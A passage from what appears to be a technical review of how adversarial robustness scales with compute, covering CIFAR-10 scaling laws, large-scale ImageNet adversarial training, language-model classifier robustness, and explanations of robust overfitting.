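The law also gives larger gains than the 320-run grid did. Near 60% accuracy, with images at FID 1.65, ten times the compute adds 5 to 6 points, against 1.4 in the fit of Debenedetti and colleagues. Both figures describe adversarially trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget. The two setups differ most in their supply of new images.

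### How much of the floor comes from the loss function

On the line above, 100% accuracy corresponds to a loss of 0.34. About 0.34 of the 0.48 would therefore remain even if the network never made a mistake, so a loss of 0.48 does not mean a 48% error rate.

The TRADES loss and the training recipe make this plausible. The recipe uses label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability of about 91% for the correct class and not 100%. Suppose a network gives exactly 91% to the right class on a clean picture and 80% after the attack, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes. It classifies both versions correctly. But the clean part of the loss is −ln 0.91 = 0.09, the divergence between the two outputs is 0.045, and TRADES multiplies the divergence by five. The total is 0.32. (This assumes that the test loss uses the true labels, without smoothing.)

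A smaller β would lower the same network's loss without changing its predictions. E therefore comes partly from the formula, and the share of remaining errors that compute can't remove is smaller than the floor's 75% share of the loss. At 10²¹ FLOPs and FID 0, the network's accuracy is 22.2 points short of perfect, and the floor accounts for 10.2 of those points, a little under half. With the best real pictures, it accounts for 16.3 of 26.7 points.

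Those figures depend on a line fitted where accuracy was well below 80%. The relationship cannot stay linear at losses below 0.34, because the line would give an accuracy above 100%. If it starts to curve at a higher loss, the ceiling will change too.

### Dividing the budget between network and pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues tested their law by using it to choose which networks to train. They compared the results with a record set by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), whose 267-million-parameter network reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, or 100 million image presentations. According to the law, that network was about three times too large for its compute budget. A 79-million-parameter network can process about 340 million images with the same compute, and one trained at that budget reached 71.59%. Another run, which used no real photographs, reached 71.7%. The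 largest network had 366 million parameters and reached 73.71% after 500 million image presentations. It trained on 300 million distinct synthetic images, mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs at a ratio of seven synthetic images to one photograph.

The last result is a fair test of the law because the run used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, six times as many as the largest run in the main fit. The law predicts 73.6% robust accuracy under PGD, or about 72.6% under AutoAttack, so the network did about a point better than predicted. The real photographs in its training data may explain the difference.

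Poor allocation therefore explains only a small part of the poor return on compute. According to the published constants, the older record run used about 30% more compute than it needed for its loss, and correcting that at a fixed budget would gain only 0.4 points. Better images probably supplied some of the 0.9 points that the smaller network gained. The optimum is also flat, and the team estimates that a network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

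Wasting a constant 30% of compute would not change the slope of the curve, just as needing nine times the compute at every scale does not. Misallocation flattens the curve only if it gets worse with scale. In the 320-run grid, the law implies that the smallest network on the short schedule used about 1.7 times the compute it needed and the largest on the long schedule about 2.2 times, if every presentation of an image counts as new data. That increase hardly changes the exponent over a thirtyfold range of compute.

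The grid's fixed set of images is a more likely cause. If a network of any size could learn only from one million distinct images, and repeats were worthless, the law would predict a limit of about 60% accuracy under PGD. The best run in the grid scored 60.14% under AutoAttack. The match is partly luck, since one million is below the fitted range and repeats do help. In results collected by Huang and colleagues, a 36-million-parameter network reached 63.35% with one million synthetic images and 400 epochs. Doubling the epochs to 800 raised this to 63.96%. With 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, the same architecture reached 67.31%. This last change tripled the compute and added 3.35 points, compared with the roughly one point expected if accuracy had kept rising with compute at the same rate as when the epochs doubled.

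### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness on CIFAR-10, which they put at about 90% based on their own small study, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs. That much computation would take 25,000 GPUs of the kind current in 2024 about 3,000 years. The estimate assumes an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. Under the scaling law, the best use of this budget is a model with 2.8 trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images. With images from the best existing generator, the same compute would give 82.8% robustness.

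Recomputing the figure from the published constants gives 88.7% at 10³⁰ FLOPs, with a ceiling of 89.8%. The average human score in the study was 90.46%, so taken literally, the law predicts that no budget is enough to reach human performance. Near the ceiling, the compute required is very sensitive to E. The value E = 0.48 could be from 0.475 to 0.485 before rounding, and with the other constants unchanged, the budget for 88.7% ranges from just under 10²⁹ to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOPs. The more complicated version of the law has a ceiling near 87%, so it cannot reach 88.7% at any budget.

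These two formulas assume that a ceiling exists. The team also fitted a plain power law, with no floor, to the best loss at each budget. For one of the better generators (FID 1.76), it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for the two formulas with floors. The team describes the three approaches as giving similar results, but on the accuracy line these losses correspond to about 88%, 80% and 79%. The plain power law's prediction is also already below the main law's floor for that generator's images. The runs behind the main fit span 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a factor of about a thousand. An estimate at 10³⁰ FLOPs is for four billion times the compute of the largest run.

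Another weakness is that the fit excludes runs that combine fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million pictures and an FID below 10, because small networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicted. This removes 12 of the 40 runs on the best pictures. With those pictures, the law's recommended setting meets all three conditions at every budget from about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, nearly the whole range of the experiments. The recommendations over that range are therefore extrapolated from runs with larger networks or smaller datasets than the law recommends.

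Two checks reduce this concern. Including the excluded runs in the fit barely changed the constants (E became 0.49 and α 0.25) and changed the predicted accuracy at 10²¹ FLOPs by only 0.3 points. The 79-million-parameter network, which lies in the excluded region, also performed at least as well as predicted. The law seems reliable for planning a run of 10²¹ or 10²² FLOPs, but at 10³⁰ it supports only the broad conclusion that scaling up the same recipe will not be enough.

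### The record since 2024

The 366-million-parameter network still held first place on RobustBench in April 2026, and the 79-million-parameter one was third. In July 2026, Bunzel found no robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard from after 2024.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports a higher result that is not on the leaderboard, 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in one of its tables) with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 302 million parameters on 50 million synthetic pictures for 10,000 epochs, showing it 500 million pictures in total and each one up to ten times. Judging from training speeds, the run took roughly a third more compute than the 73.71% one.

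For a WideResNet of that size, the law predicts about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack even if every repeated picture counts as new. The transformer did 3 points better, so the law's constants describe a family of networks, not adversarial training in general. Repeated pictures also helped the transformer a surprising amount. Extending its training from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs raised its accuracy by 2.8 points, from 72.17% to 74.97%, while the law predicts a 2.5-point gain for a WideResNet trained on five times as many new pictures. Ten passes over 50 million pictures may be nearly as good as one pass over 500 million, at least for this architecture. Repeats helped less in the example with one million pictures, where each had already appeared some 15 to 20 times. Doubling the training there added only about a third of the gain the law predicts from doubling the number of new pictures.

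*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a still higher figure, 76.63%, for a network that behaves randomly at test time and had no adversarial training. The test used a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. RobustBench excludes such defences because, as Huang and colleagues note, attacks designed for them have often broken them. The figure is not comparable with the others and does not show how adversarial training scales.

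No later study appears to have refitted the CIFAR-10 law, for transformers or for anything else. The closest study, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025), concerns text search and found that robustness followed a scaling law in adversarially trained models but not in ordinary ones. A refit could build on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, public code that derives the laws from training runs.

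### The terms of the law and the proposed explanations

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the N term as error from limited capacity and the D term as error from limited data. It also warns that such laws are local empirical models whose slopes can differ between regimes. With that caveat, we can use the law to divide up the errors of the 73.71% network. The law predicts a shortfall of 26.4 points for this network under PGD.

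| Part of the law | Points lost | Proposed explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A/N^α | 4.4 | too little capacity |
| B′/D^β | 5.6 | too few pictures |
| E′ − E | 6.1 | imperfect synthetic pictures |
| E | 10.2 | a ceiling on robust accuracy |

Among the causes that training could remove, data appears to account for the most, nearly 12 points if quality and quantity are counted together. The ceiling is the largest single item, but its estimate also depends most on extrapolation.

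The scaling law has no term for robust overfitting, which sets in when a network trains repeatedly on the same images. The single-pass design made this unlikely, but with a fixed dataset it would make the loss curve flatten or turn upward, which a sum of falling power laws cannot reproduce. The law also has no term for difficult optimisation, which may affect every run. If larger networks are harder to train against an attack, the fitted α would be smaller, and if every network stops short of its best possible weights, the fitted E would be larger. Telling these causes apart takes experiments that change the optimiser or the attack while holding N and D fixed.

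## Evidence from larger image datasets and language-model classifiers

All the exponents for adversarial training so far come from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, adversarial training gains much more from extra compute if the number of training images also grows, though it still seems to gain less than standard training. Studies of language-model classifiers instead measure the compute that a model of a given size needs to reach a set level of robustness.

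### ImageNet with a fixed set of pictures

Tests on ImageNet usually allow a perturbation of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), one network trained for 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 56.1% at that budget and 30.4% at 8/255. Robust accuracies on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable, and a slope measured at 4/255 may not hold at 8/255.

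Singh and colleagues mainly studied architecture. They compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, and replaced the first layer of each, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. This change raised a small vision transformer's robust accuracy from 31.8% to 34.4%. Changing the training recipe had a larger effect. For the smallest ConvNeXt with the new first layer, starting from a classifier that had already had standard training and using stronger data augmentation raised robust accuracy from 37.6% to 47.5%. Training six times as long then added only 2.0 percentage points.

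A larger network was a better use of compute than a longer run. With the same recipe and 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt that uses 3.5 times as many FLOPs per picture as the smallest one reached 54.4%, a gain of 6.9 points. Training this larger network for five times as many epochs added 1.8 points. Converted to error, the exponent is about 0.11 for network size and 0.02 for epochs. The exponent for network size matches the one Thompson and colleagues found for standard ImageNet classifiers, also measured against FLOPs per picture. But it comes from only three networks, and the gain fell from 4.9 points for the first doubling in size to 2.0 for the second.

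Stronger attacks during training added little. Going from two attack steps to three raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points for the smallest ConvNeXt and 0.14 points for the largest.

### Up to a billion parameters and a billion pictures

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) increased the number of pictures as well. Their method, AdvXL, trains vision transformers with up to a billion parameters on up to 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. These pictures have no class labels, so a frozen text encoder from CLIP, a system that matches pictures with captions, turns each caption into a vector, and the network learns to give the altered picture a matching vector.

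At that scale, ordinary adversarial training would have taken too much compute, so Wang and colleagues split it into two stages. The first and much longer stage uses images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels or smaller and only one or two attack steps. The second uses 224 by 224 pixels and three steps. In a trial with their smallest network, shrinking the images cut the compute to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Using one attack step in the first stage gave the same accuracy as using three, with half the compute. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%. They estimate that training their largest model at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

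The next table gives their main runs. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Distinct pictures | Pictures shown in the first stage | Compute (first run = 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 1.3 million | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
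| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The paper's compute figures appear to include only forward passes, one for each attack step and one for the weight update. If so, adding the backward passes would more than double the totals but hardly change the ratios between runs.

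With only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, making the network larger soon helped little. ViT-L gained 2.2 points over ViT-B for 3.4 times the compute, but ViT-H gained only 0.2 points over ViT-L for another 3.4-fold increase. With 13 million images and a longer schedule, ViT-H was 2.2 points better than ViT-L. ViT-L also gained 1.4 points, with no extra training compute, when the 256 million images it saw during training were drawn from 13 million distinct images instead of 1.3 million. At nearly equal compute, ViT-L with 400 million images did better than ViT-H with 13 million.

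From the first run to the last, compute increased 77-fold and robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The exponent for error is 0.09, so ten times the compute removes 19% of the remaining errors, compared with 3.5% in the 320-run CIFAR-10 grid. The return did not shrink with scale, as the last 4.4-fold increase in compute removed 16% of the remaining errors. Part of that gain may come from better data, because the billion-image dataset was also more carefully filtered than the 400-million-image one.

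The results under AutoAttack are similar. After another short training stage at 336 by 336 pixels, ViT-H reached 69.8%, and the billion-parameter ViT-g reached 71.0% with 1.6 times the compute. The best earlier model on ImageNet reached 59.6% with about a twelfth of ViT-g's compute.

The slope also depends on the architecture. ConvNeXt was 1.7 points more robust than the vision transformer at the smallest scale, but 3.7 points less robust when both had larger networks and 400 million extra training images. Some of the reversal is because the transformer's compute per image grew by a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.2 for ConvNeXt.

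### Standard training on ImageNet still gains faster

Wang and colleagues trained no standard classifiers for comparison, but the curve that Zhai and colleagues fitted to standard vision transformers is a rough substitute. On that curve, raising clean accuracy from 52.5% to 68.2% takes about 4.6 times the compute. The same increase in the robust accuracy of the AdvXL networks took 77 times the compute.

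The AdvXL networks also improved slowly on unaltered pictures. Their clean accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3% with that 77-fold increase in compute, while the standard curve covers the same range with about an 11-fold increase. If the comparison is sound, adversarial training also slows gains in clean accuracy, and the stricter test of robust accuracy does not fully explain the gap.

Both comparisons are rough. The first extends the standard curve down to a third of a core-day, below the smallest budget in the earlier table. The curve also follows the best standard models at each budget, while the AdvXL figures come from single runs not chosen to be compute-optimal. Still, these differences probably don't entirely explain the gap between a factor of 77 and a factor of 4.6. The slow gain from compute is less pronounced on ImageNet than in the CIFAR-10 grid, but it does not seem specific to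 CIFAR-10.

Two of the AdvXL researchers later worked with Bartoldson on a complete vision-language model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP image encoder adversarially from scratch on about a billion captioned pictures. The model classifies ImageNet pictures by comparing them with the class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. It reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. Two earlier methods, which briefly fine-tuned a standard CLIP model adversarially on ImageNet, reached robust accuracies of 42.5% and 35.4%. The gap was wider on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles, where the new model reached 42.9% and the better of the other two reached 13.1%.

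The new model is larger than the fine-tuned ones and was adversarially trained on far more images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting adversarial training earlier. We also can't estimate a scaling trend from a single large model. Still, the result suggests that image models can learn a good deal more robustness than a short adversarial fine-tuning gives them.

Scale without adversarial training helps much less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers 36 vision models, mostly without adversarial training, whose training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The success rate of attacks without access to the network's internals fell only logarithmically with data and model size.

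### Language-model classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how the robustness of text classifiers changes with model size. Most of their models came from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, all pretrained (first trained to predict text) on the same 300 billion tokens. Howe and colleagues replaced the last layer of each model with a classification layer, leaving between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples. They also used models from the newer Qwen2.5 family.

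The models were tested on six classification tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer. Each attack uses an automated search to find a short string of fixed length, which it adds to a text that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of these texts that the model then gets wrong. An attacker with more compute can search longer for a string that works.

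Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack, and size made no difference on the word-length task. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise reports that the benefit of size in instruction-following Qwen2.5 models varies with the type of attack.

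Howe and colleagues adversarially trained the fine-tuned classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. They strengthened the attack each round. On several tasks the attack success rate dropped from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

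Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach the same attack success rate, but they needed more FLOPs because attacking and training on each example takes more compute. Howe and colleagues describe larger models as more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it.

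### The cost of reaching 10% attack success

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Jeremy Canale ran a preregistered analysis of the public data from these runs. The main analysis covers eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters on the spam task, with two random seeds each. In all 16 runs, attack success fell below 10% and was still below it at the next checkpoint. The compute needed for this grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters and the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78.

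Pretraining compute grows faster, in proportion to the parameter count N. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 300 billion × N FLOPs. The table compares the two ends of the range.

| | Smallest model | Largest model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 7.6 million | 2.6 billion | 340 |
| Pretraining FLOPs | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 340 |
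| Share of pretraining compute needed to reach the target | 0.3% | 0.03% | 1/10 |
| Adversarial training FLOPs | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 34 |

The largest model thus needs about 34 times as much adversarial training compute as the smallest, as Howe and colleagues' finding implies, but only a tenth as much when measured as a fraction of each model's pretraining compute. Whether robustness takes more or less compute as models grow depends on whether a developer cares about the absolute amount or the fraction.

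The number of training examples, which falls as N^−0.42, connects these results. The largest model needs about a twelfth as many examples as the smallest, but each example takes roughly 340 times as much compute, because the compute for a forward or backward pass is proportional to N. Total compute therefore grows as N^(1 − 0.42) = N^0.58, close to the exponent of 0.60 that Canale measured directly.

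The exponent was also below 1 for the other tasks with this attack, at 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word length. The word length result is not clear under the preregistered rule, because its interval reaches 0.93 after correction for the number of analyses, which is too close to 1. Changing the target on the spam task to 5% or 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, respectively.

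The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues wanted to spend similar compute on every model, so they trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5. Since the attack grows stronger over the whole run, small models spend many more rounds on weak attacks. This plausibly inflates the compute they need and makes the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one recipe and give an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion. There is also weak evidence (p = 0.06) that the exponent rises with size, which makes it risky to extend the trend to much larger models. Each size has only two seeds, though the exponents from each seed alone are similar, at 0.65 and 0.55.

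The exponent also comes from only one training attack, the guided search. When the models trained against random strings instead, none reached the target of 10% attack success against the guided search at any checkpoint. Their lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. We therefore can't compare how much compute models of different sizes need to reach the target with that training method.

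### Return on compute and cost to a fixed target

The CIFAR-10 studies ask how far robust error falls when the compute budget grows. Canale fixed the attack success rate and asked how the necessary compute changes with model size. Either quantity can change without the other. Suppose that a model with N parameters reaches attack success rate s at a cost of

C = a · N^0.60 · s^(−1/γ)

For a model of fixed size, attack success falls as C^(−γ), so γ measures the return on compute. With γ = 1, halving the attack success rate takes twice the compute. With γ = 0.1, it takes about a thousand times the compute. In both cases, the compute needed to reach a given target grows as N^0.60. The 0.60 exponent therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.015 from the 320-run grid or the 0.117 from the CIFAR-10 scaling law.

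The two settings even lead to opposite conclusions about network size. On the spam task, the smallest model reaches the target with the least compute, because all sizes can reach it. Even the model with 7.6 million parameters classifies 98% of unaltered emails correctly, so an attack success rate of 10% leaves it with a robust accuracy of about 88%. No CIFAR-10 network comes near that figure, and under the CIFAR-10 scaling law, the best network size increases with the compute budget.

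However, the 88% accuracy was measured against one kind of search with a fixed number of steps, and a stronger attack would lower it. Howe and colleagues found that when attacker and defender both double their compute, attack success rises at every model size they studied. Larger models reduced the attacker's advantage, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

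The runs also differ in how much training came before them. A CIFAR-10 network usually starts from random weights and trains on altered pictures throughout, so nearly all its compute goes into adversarial training. Pretraining the Pythia classifiers had already taken at least 300 times as much compute as they then needed to reach the 10% target. They may have needed so little because of what they had learned from 300 billion tokens of text, and because tasks such as spam detection are easy. The CLIP models given a short adversarial fine-tuning also had large-scale standard pretraining, but they still performed much worse than the one trained adversarially from scratch.

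## Robust overfitting: when longer training makes robustness worse

Image networks trained adversarially from scratch often make a hundred or more passes over the same pictures. After a certain point, further passes make them easier to fool on new pictures, even though they keep getting better at withstanding attacks on the training pictures. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) called this robust overfitting. Robust overfitting explains much of why repeated passes over a fixed dataset help so little, but not why adversarial training also improves slowly when almost every picture is new.

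### The dip and the climb

In their main experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with the usual budget of 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error (the share of test pictures the network gets wrong under attack) fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4%, while the robust error on the training pictures kept falling. The clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so tracking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

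TRADES has the same problem. Its published robust error of 43.4% came from a run that stopped one epoch after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues ran the public code on the longer schedule, the error was 44.1% at its lowest and 50.6% at the end. Plain min-max training with the same network and attack had an error of 42.3% when stopped at its best point, slightly better than the published TRADES result. Much of the apparent progress in training methods since 2017 therefore came from stopping at the right time.

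The pattern also appeared on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of ten) and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result comes from continuing to train a published model, and the model's final error varied a lot from epoch to epoch. Rice and colleagues also tested ℓ2 budgets, which limit the combined size of all changes to a picture. With a budget of 128/255, the error rose by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 5.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on SVHN.

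By contrast, the test accuracy of standard networks usually keeps improving or levels off, even when practitioners train them until they fit nearly every training picture. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that after 200 epochs of adversarial training, a ResNet-18 (a smaller network than the WideResNets) withstood attacks on 84% of the training pictures but only 43% of the test pictures. In standard training, the gap between training and test accuracy stays below 10 points.

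### Why extra passes can have a negative return

In the main CIFAR-10 run, the second half of the compute raised the robust error by about 8 points. Rice and colleagues saw an even clearer case with a one-step attack. A 50-epoch run with a fast learning-rate schedule finished at 53.2% robust error. A 200-epoch run with the usual schedule used four times the compute and reached a low of 53.7%, but finished at 59.8%.

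Early stopping avoids the loss. The developer sets aside some training pictures, tests the network on them throughout the run, and keeps the saved copy that does best. With 1,000 pictures set aside, Rice and colleagues got a ResNet-18 with a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they picked the best copy using the test set. Training past the best point then does no harm, but it uses compute without improving the result. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) treats early stopping as a default. The 320-run study also kept the best copy from each run, so its flat curve reflects a lack of further gains rather than the decline.

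Changing the learning rate schedule does not solve the problem. Rice and colleagues tried several schedules that lower the rate more smoothly, one of them over 500 epochs. Robust overfitting still occurred, and none matched the lowest error reached with the abrupt schedule. Keeping the learning rate high prevents the decline, but robust accuracy then stays roughly level, so training longer gains little.

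Robust overfitting mainly reduces the benefit of repeated passes over the training data, and larger networks still gain from their extra compute. As Rice and colleagues widened their network, the lowest robust error reached during training kept falling, although every width lost robustness in later epochs. Singh and colleagues likewise found on ImageNet that a larger network was a better use of compute than a longer run.

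### Memorised pictures

A network can fit a training picture by learning features that other pictures share, or by memorising details specific to it. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested which happens with hard pictures, the ones a network misclassifies most often during training. They adversarially trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest pictures. Under attack, the first network classified up to 100% of those pictures correctly, and the second classified 0% correctly. Learning from the other 45,000 pictures had not helped the second network with the hard ones. When they left out the 5,000 easiest pictures instead, the network still classified many of them correctly.

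The same pictures are useful in standard training. A standard network trained only on the 10,000 hardest reached 77.6% clean accuracy, close to the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, the hardest pictures gave 8.7% robust accuracy, which is below the 10% from random guessing, and the easiest gave 39.6%. Removing the 10,000 hardest pictures, a fifth of the full training set, raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, although clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Removing more made robustness worse again.

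In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six methods and ten random seeds, and identified 5,217 CIFAR-10 training pictures that every network got wrong under attack at its best checkpoint. They found that the labels of these pictures, which they call robustly unlearnable, are close to useless in adversarial training. When they shuffled only these labels and trained again, robust test accuracy rose and fell almost as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable pictures did severe damage. In another test, they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable pictures with unlearnable ones, and robust overfitting worsened as the share increased.

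An unlearnable picture need not be faulty, since the number of unlearnable pictures depends on the attack budget and the network. With a budget of 2/255, only 38 pictures were unlearnable for ResNet-18. At 8/255, 1,559 were unlearnable for a much larger WideResNet, less than a third of the number for ResNet-18 at the same budget. A correctly labelled picture can therefore act like a mislabelled one if the attack hides the features a particular network could have used.

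Lee and Chung call unlearnable pictures the primary driver of robust overfitting, but the number of these pictures does not predict how severe the overfitting is. In separate tests described below, the same WideResNet lost 6.1 points after its best checkpoint and ResNet-18 lost 5.2. This may be because a larger network has fewer unlearnable pictures but memorises them more thoroughly.

Lee and Chung also examined which test pictures lose robustness. In plain adversarial training, the network classified 10.2% of the test pictures correctly under attack at the best checkpoint but not at the end, and 3.3% changed in the other direction, for a net loss of 6.9 points. Without an attack, the final network still correctly classified more than 95% of the pictures that had lost robustness, but its accuracy on them fell almost to zero as the attack budget rose to 8/255. The decision boundary has moved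 closer to these pictures, so a smaller alteration is enough to change the label. This explains how robust error can rise while clean error falls.

### Sharp minima

Memorisation shows up in how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation* measured how much the loss under attack rises when the weights move a short distance in a random direction. Up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, the loss hardly changed. In later epochs it rose more and more steeply as the gap between training and test robustness widened. The network was then in a sharp minimum, where it fits the training images only while its weights stay close to their exact values.

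The paper's remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the pictures. It solves

minimise over w: the maximum, over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ in each layer, of the average attacked loss at w + v

where γ is typically between 0.1% and 1%. Each training step first shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and then applies the resulting update to the original weights. This takes about 8% more training time. On CIFAR-10, it raised ResNet-18's final robust accuracy under PGD from 44.44% to 54.73%, and its best from 52.79% to 55.39%.

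This result shows that preventing sharp minima helps, but flatness alone is not enough. Among the training methods the paper compared, plain training with early stopping had the flattest loss but was not the most robust. Increasing γ to 2% made the loss flatter still but lowered robust accuracy. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise found that large weight perturbations lower the best robust accuracy, and attributed AWP's gain mainly to a reduction in robust overfitting. Sharpness may be an effect of memorisation rather than a separate cause of robust overfitting.

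### The attack and the learning rate

Neither explanation so far accounts for when robust overfitting starts. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as a contest between the attack and the network's ability to fit the attacked pictures. At a high learning rate, the weight updates are too coarse for the network to memorise fine details, and robust accuracy stays level. At a lower rate, the smaller updates let it fit those details, so the attack no longer succeeds on the training pictures.

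To test this, they moved the drop in learning rate to different epochs. Robust overfitting began right after the drop each time, and did not occur without one. They also saved attacked training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60. In later epochs, a network without the drop still misclassified more than three quarters of these images, while one with the drop got most of them right. However, in Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs, which started at a tenth of the usual learning rate, robust overfitting began before any drop, so the drop is not essential.

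Wang and colleagues' explanation also makes a more specific prediction. Suppose the attack adds deer-like features to a training picture of a horse, and the network memorises the result as a horse. The network now associates some deer-like features with horses, so an attack should more easily make it mistake real deer for horses. Horse-to-deer errors in training should therefore be followed by more deer-to-horse errors in testing. Wang and colleagues found this reversed pattern across pairs of classes after the drop, and almost no sign of it in runs without one. General explanations such as sharp minima do not predict this pattern.

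The contest also explains why a stronger attack does not always worsen robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained networks with perturbation budgets from 0 to 20/255. Robust overfitting increased up to about 10/255 and then became milder, presumably because the network could no longer memorise images altered that heavily.

### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation based on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network tell cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, which is penalised when the label gives "car" a probability of 100%. Early in training, wheels still reduce the loss because they rule out the other eight classes. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only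 by relying less on wheels and more on features unique to cars.

Wei and colleagues measured how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked pictures, and how much these contributions overlapped between classes. The overlap grew until the best checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had shrunk considerably by epoch 200. It hardly changed when the network learned from a teacher network's soft labels, which can give "truck" some probability on a picture of a car. Soft labels also reduce robust overfitting. This evidence is only a correlation, because no experiment restored the shared features while keeping everything else the same.

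Lee and Chung's results suggest another reason why soft labels help. They trained ResNet-18 networks with five teaching methods and two teachers, one that gave confident labels to the unlearnable pictures and one that gave uncertain labels. Robust accuracy fell after its peak by an average of 7.2 points with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. The confident teacher was the more robust of the two, with 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack against 57.7%. Its confident labels apparently pushed the smaller networks to memorise pictures that they could not learn any other way. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, because uncertain labels also leave more probability for similar classes.

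### When overfitting is harmless

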